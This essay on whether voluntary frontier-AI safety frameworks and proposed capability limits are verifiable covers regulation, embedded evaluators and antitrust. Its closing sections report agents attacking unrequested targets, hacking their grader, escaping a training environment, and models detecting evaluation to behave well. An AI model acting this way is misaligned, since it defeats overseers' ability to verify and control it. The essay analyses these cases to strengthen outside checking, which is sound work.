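The American federal government has moved from voluntary access to AI models towards control over their release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request,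 and launched it publicly on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's compliance was nominally voluntary, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models.

In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, started work on a system for reporting AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic had promised outside review only in certain cases, and the index had criticised the leading frameworks for lacking independent audits.

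*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to test advanced models and block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None had become law by 4 December. The regulator would decide whether to block a model, a decision that the companies' own frameworks had left to their executives, and a developer would not be exempt from the rules merely because a competitor was careless.

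## Does the lesson carry over to frontier AI developers?

The lesson from journals, bar associations, newsrooms and conferences may carry over to frontier AI developers, whose safety frameworks also became similar before any law required them.

1. Uncertainty and public attention lead rival organisations to publish similar rules.
2. Similar rules do not show that anyone's conduct has changed.
3. Voluntary rules change conduct mainly where an outsider can see a breach and withhold something valuable.
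4. Frontier developers write, apply and judge their own rules.

If all four hold, the similarity of the frameworks is weak evidence of safety until someone outside the companies can check what they do.

Evidence is weak when we would expect to see it whether or not the claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careful, and that 95 percent of careful developers and 80 percent of careless ones would publish a standard framework. Among developers with a framework, the careful share is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.40), or 54 percent, barely above the original 50 percent. If an outside inspection passed 95 percent of careful developers but only 20 percent of careless ones, the careful share among those that passed would be 83 percent. Published frameworks are therefore a poor way to find out whether developers are careful, though this does not imply that they are careless.

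### Good reasons to agree

Developers may have converged without imitating one another, because testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards is sensible. Similar ideas have appeared in China, where, according to Zhang and colleagues, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues also describe governments in different parts of the world as reaching similar conclusions independently. Such independent agreement would count in the rules' favour.

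It is hard to show that the companies arrived at similar rules independently, since METR had proposed the format and later companies could read the earlier frameworks. Even if they had all worked alone, their agreement would only support the view that the rules are good, and would not show that companies follow them. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Developers have reasons, some of them good, to publish similar rules whether or not they mean to keep them.

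### Authors are not companies

Low disclosure rates at journals are a poor guide to what developers will do. An author decides in private whether to disclose using a chatbot, and the editor has no control over it. A company, by contrast, can assign staff to run a safety test and refuse to release a model until a named executive has signed the results. Anthropic reported minor lapses in its first year, as one would expect of an organisation that mostly follows its own procedures.

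Chemical manufacturers are a better comparison. They had the same power over their own staff, yet members of the Responsible Care programme improved no faster than other firms. The companies could have met its aims but had too little reason to.

Developers can also amend their own frameworks whenever they like, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. An author who dislikes a disclosure rule can break it or send the paper elsewhere, but cannot change it. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps eight and withdraws the other two before they become burdensome. An auditor who compares its conduct with the current text will find that it kept all eight remaining promises, although the two it withdrew may have mattered most. For developers, the second premise therefore needs the addition that even good compliance may show little if the company can change the rule first.

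### Who could withhold something from a developer

The third premise rests on a few cases, most of which had an official gatekeeper such as an editor, a court or a regulator. Developers may answer to less formal gatekeepers.

Employees are the most plausible candidates. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, who can see what happens inside the company and can leave it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it because it works quietly.

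Employees have also acted together. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies joined the calls for restraint in July 2026. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

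The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. Employees who see a breach may also be unable to talk about it. An older law review article, Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies' trade secrecy claims hide the harm their algorithms do, and proposes stronger whistleblower protection as a counterweight.

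Customers see much less. A hospital that buys access to a model can test the model's answers, but it cannot find out whether the developer tested for biological risks on time. Insurers, who helped discipline nuclear operators, would have a similar interest in AI only if developers had to pay for the damage their models do. Amodei wants to keep that liability even for companies that comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

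On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it was delaying the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. Investors evidently did not object to the announcement, but one morning's price is weak evidence, and the restraint was mild. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, rather than 14.

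### How quickly rivals would have to notice

A handful of companies can watch one another more easily than thousands of journals can watch millions of authors. Five developers have only ten pairs to monitor, and each has experts who understand the others' work. American nuclear operators were in a similar position and inspected each other's plants.

Developers' incentives are less favourable, however. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone slowed down but each gains by racing while the others hold back. If companies face this choice month after month, restraint can last, provided that a cheat loses the others' cooperation soon enough. A company does better to keep its word when

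dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

R is the value of a month in which everyone holds back, T the value of a month of secret racing while the others hold back, and P the value of a month in which everyone races. Rivals take k months to notice secret racing, and d is how much the company values next month compared with this one.

With invented values of R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. A company that values next month at 0.9 of this one will keep its word if rivals would notice cheating within six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), but not if they would need seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If it values next month at only 0.7 of this one, rivals would have to notice within one month. A company that expects the race to end soon also places little value on future cooperation, so rivals must detect cheating faster as the technology gets closer to a decisive stage.

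Companies are not well placed to do so, because they can examine one another's released models but not the ones still in training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by acknowledging that the world cannot see what happens there. Some frameworks also let a company loosen its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, so a company that notices a breach may copy it. The third premise still holds despite this objection, with employees as the main exception.

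### From self-assessment to embedded evaluators

Unlike an editor dealing with an author who breaks a rule, a developer judging its own conduct has a strong incentive to be lenient. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was about to go public and was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow.

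Still, the fourth premise was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so that they could verify its commitments and report incidents. He called this the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable, and the evaluators had begun work by November. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gave a more critical summary of the terms, which ended with "police yourselves".

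METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if the aim is to slow the race. METR had kept the right to say that redactions had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learn what informed outsiders concluded, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

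*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires outsiders to be able to observe conduct, and a competent body to be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help outsiders observe conduct. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority with power over the bank, and METR has no power over Anthropic. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, it was not enforcing the company's framework. Rost, who rated six existing arrangements by himself, considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest in design, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems.

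A commitment that proves little about present conduct can still be useful as a starting point for law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. California's law already borrows the form of the companies' frameworks. Companies may also accept stricter rules in law than they will adopt alone, because a law binds their rivals too. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is an example. The risk is that legislators never add what the companies left out of their commitments.

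### A limit on how well a model predicts text

The most ambitious call for shared rules came on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

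As a measure they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. A language model reads a text one word fragment at a time and gives each possible next fragment a probability. The measure depends on the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next:

loss = −(average of ln probability given to the correct fragment)

perplexity = e^loss

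If a model gave the correct fragment a probability of ½ the first time and ¼ the second, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04 and the perplexity 2.8. The model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

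The measure is attractive because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before a model has learned to act as an assistant. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. It looks like the kind of observable act that made trial registration work.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss is a poor limit on its own, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards other ways of improving models. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results on tasks and can improve it greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss,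 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. If developers had to stop at a certain loss, they could rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Companies could easily game the limit because each measures loss on its own private code. Suppose the limit forbids a loss below 0.76, and a new model scores 0.74 on the company's usual test. If the company replaced a tenth of the test with messier code on which the model scores 1.2, the average would rise to 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.79, and the same model would be within the limit. Even honest companies could not compare their figures, since one company's code may be more predictable than another's.

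An outside body could fix part of this by running every model on the same secret text. It would need access to models that developers normally keep private, and it would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data. This would not measure reinforcement learning, so the body would also need to test finished models or see records of how much computing power each company uses for each stage of training. Anthropic has proposed the allocation of computing power as one of three public measures, along with the share of research done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

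The OpenAI proposal is much weaker on the other two tests. According to Constantin, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The table compares it with the other recent plans.

| Plan | Observable act | Outside checker | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | A score that each company measures on its own text | None named | Nothing named |
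| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The date on which a new model starts work on its successor | Embedded evaluators, if they can see the records | Reputation, though Anthropic can change the rule |
| The White House accord | Audits and board oversight | External auditors | Reputation, unless the government makes it binding |
| Amodei's proposed law | A wait of 60 to 90 days, among other duties | Embedded evaluators | Whatever penalty legislators attach |

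Anthropic's 14-day wait is more modest than OpenAI's limits but easier to check, because a date is harder to manipulate than a score. But a company whose staff use AI for most of their work could argue about what counts as improving the next model.

OpenAI's proposal may improve, since the company's leaders presented it as a starting point and few standards begin with a full enforcement system. But improvement can take a long time, as it did with Responsible Care, which went about fifteen years without outside certification.

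### Competitors who agree to slow down

A penalty that competitors impose on each other raises a problem under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade but generally lets each company decide alone how fast to work. A joint promise to hold back a better product can look much like a cartel, whatever the motive.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his essay. Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported their claim that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement. The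 claim has an obvious weakness, since people can publicly favour the same policy without agreeing to anything. But even a successful defence is expensive, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

Nicholas Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI, had described this deterrent before the suit. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny might discourage joint testing and sharing of safety information even when they clearly help. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

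The legal risk is in tension with the third premise. If developers each adopt the same limit separately, as Kaplan understands Pachocki's proposal, their legal risk is lower, but none can hold the others to it. An agreement with penalties might change their conduct, but it would be much easier to challenge in court. The chemical industry's association faced a similar difficulty.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. A waiver would let companies compare safeguards without fear of being sued. It could also let the leading firms agree on rules that suit them and hamper smaller rivals, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety limit from an agreement to spend less. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption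 but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement to delay products.

A legislature could avoid the difficulty by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, or a government could approve a specific agreement and appoint the checker. Either way, the shared rule would no longer be voluntary, and the remaining question would be whether the government could write a good one.

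### Where the comparison could break down

Developers could do better than the record of other voluntary rules suggests if they come to treat one another's accidents as their own, as nuclear operators did. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. If the public and governments blamed the whole industry for one company's failure, each developer would have a reason to police the others.

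A good sign would be a company keeping a promise that hurts its business while a careless competitor is close behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment. That is more than most voluntary schemes have produced, but OpenAI was reacting to its own accident. Anthropic's delay, from November to January, will be an early test of whether rivals slow down when a leader does. An even better sign would be a company changing its plans because an evaluator published an unwelcome finding.

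The comparison could also fail in the other direction, because some dangers of frontier AI have no counterpart in publishing or law. An editor can retract a paper and a court can strike out a brief, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them. Gatekeepers who act only when a model goes on sale will also miss any harm it does during testing.

An AI model, unlike a manuscript, may also interfere with its own inspection. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and he argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents tried to hack the system that was grading them. Such behaviour might make even an outside check weak evidence. If a careless developer's models passed inspection 70 percent of the time instead of 20 percent because they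 behaved well when tested, a pass would raise the chance that the developer was careful from 50 percent to only 58 percent.
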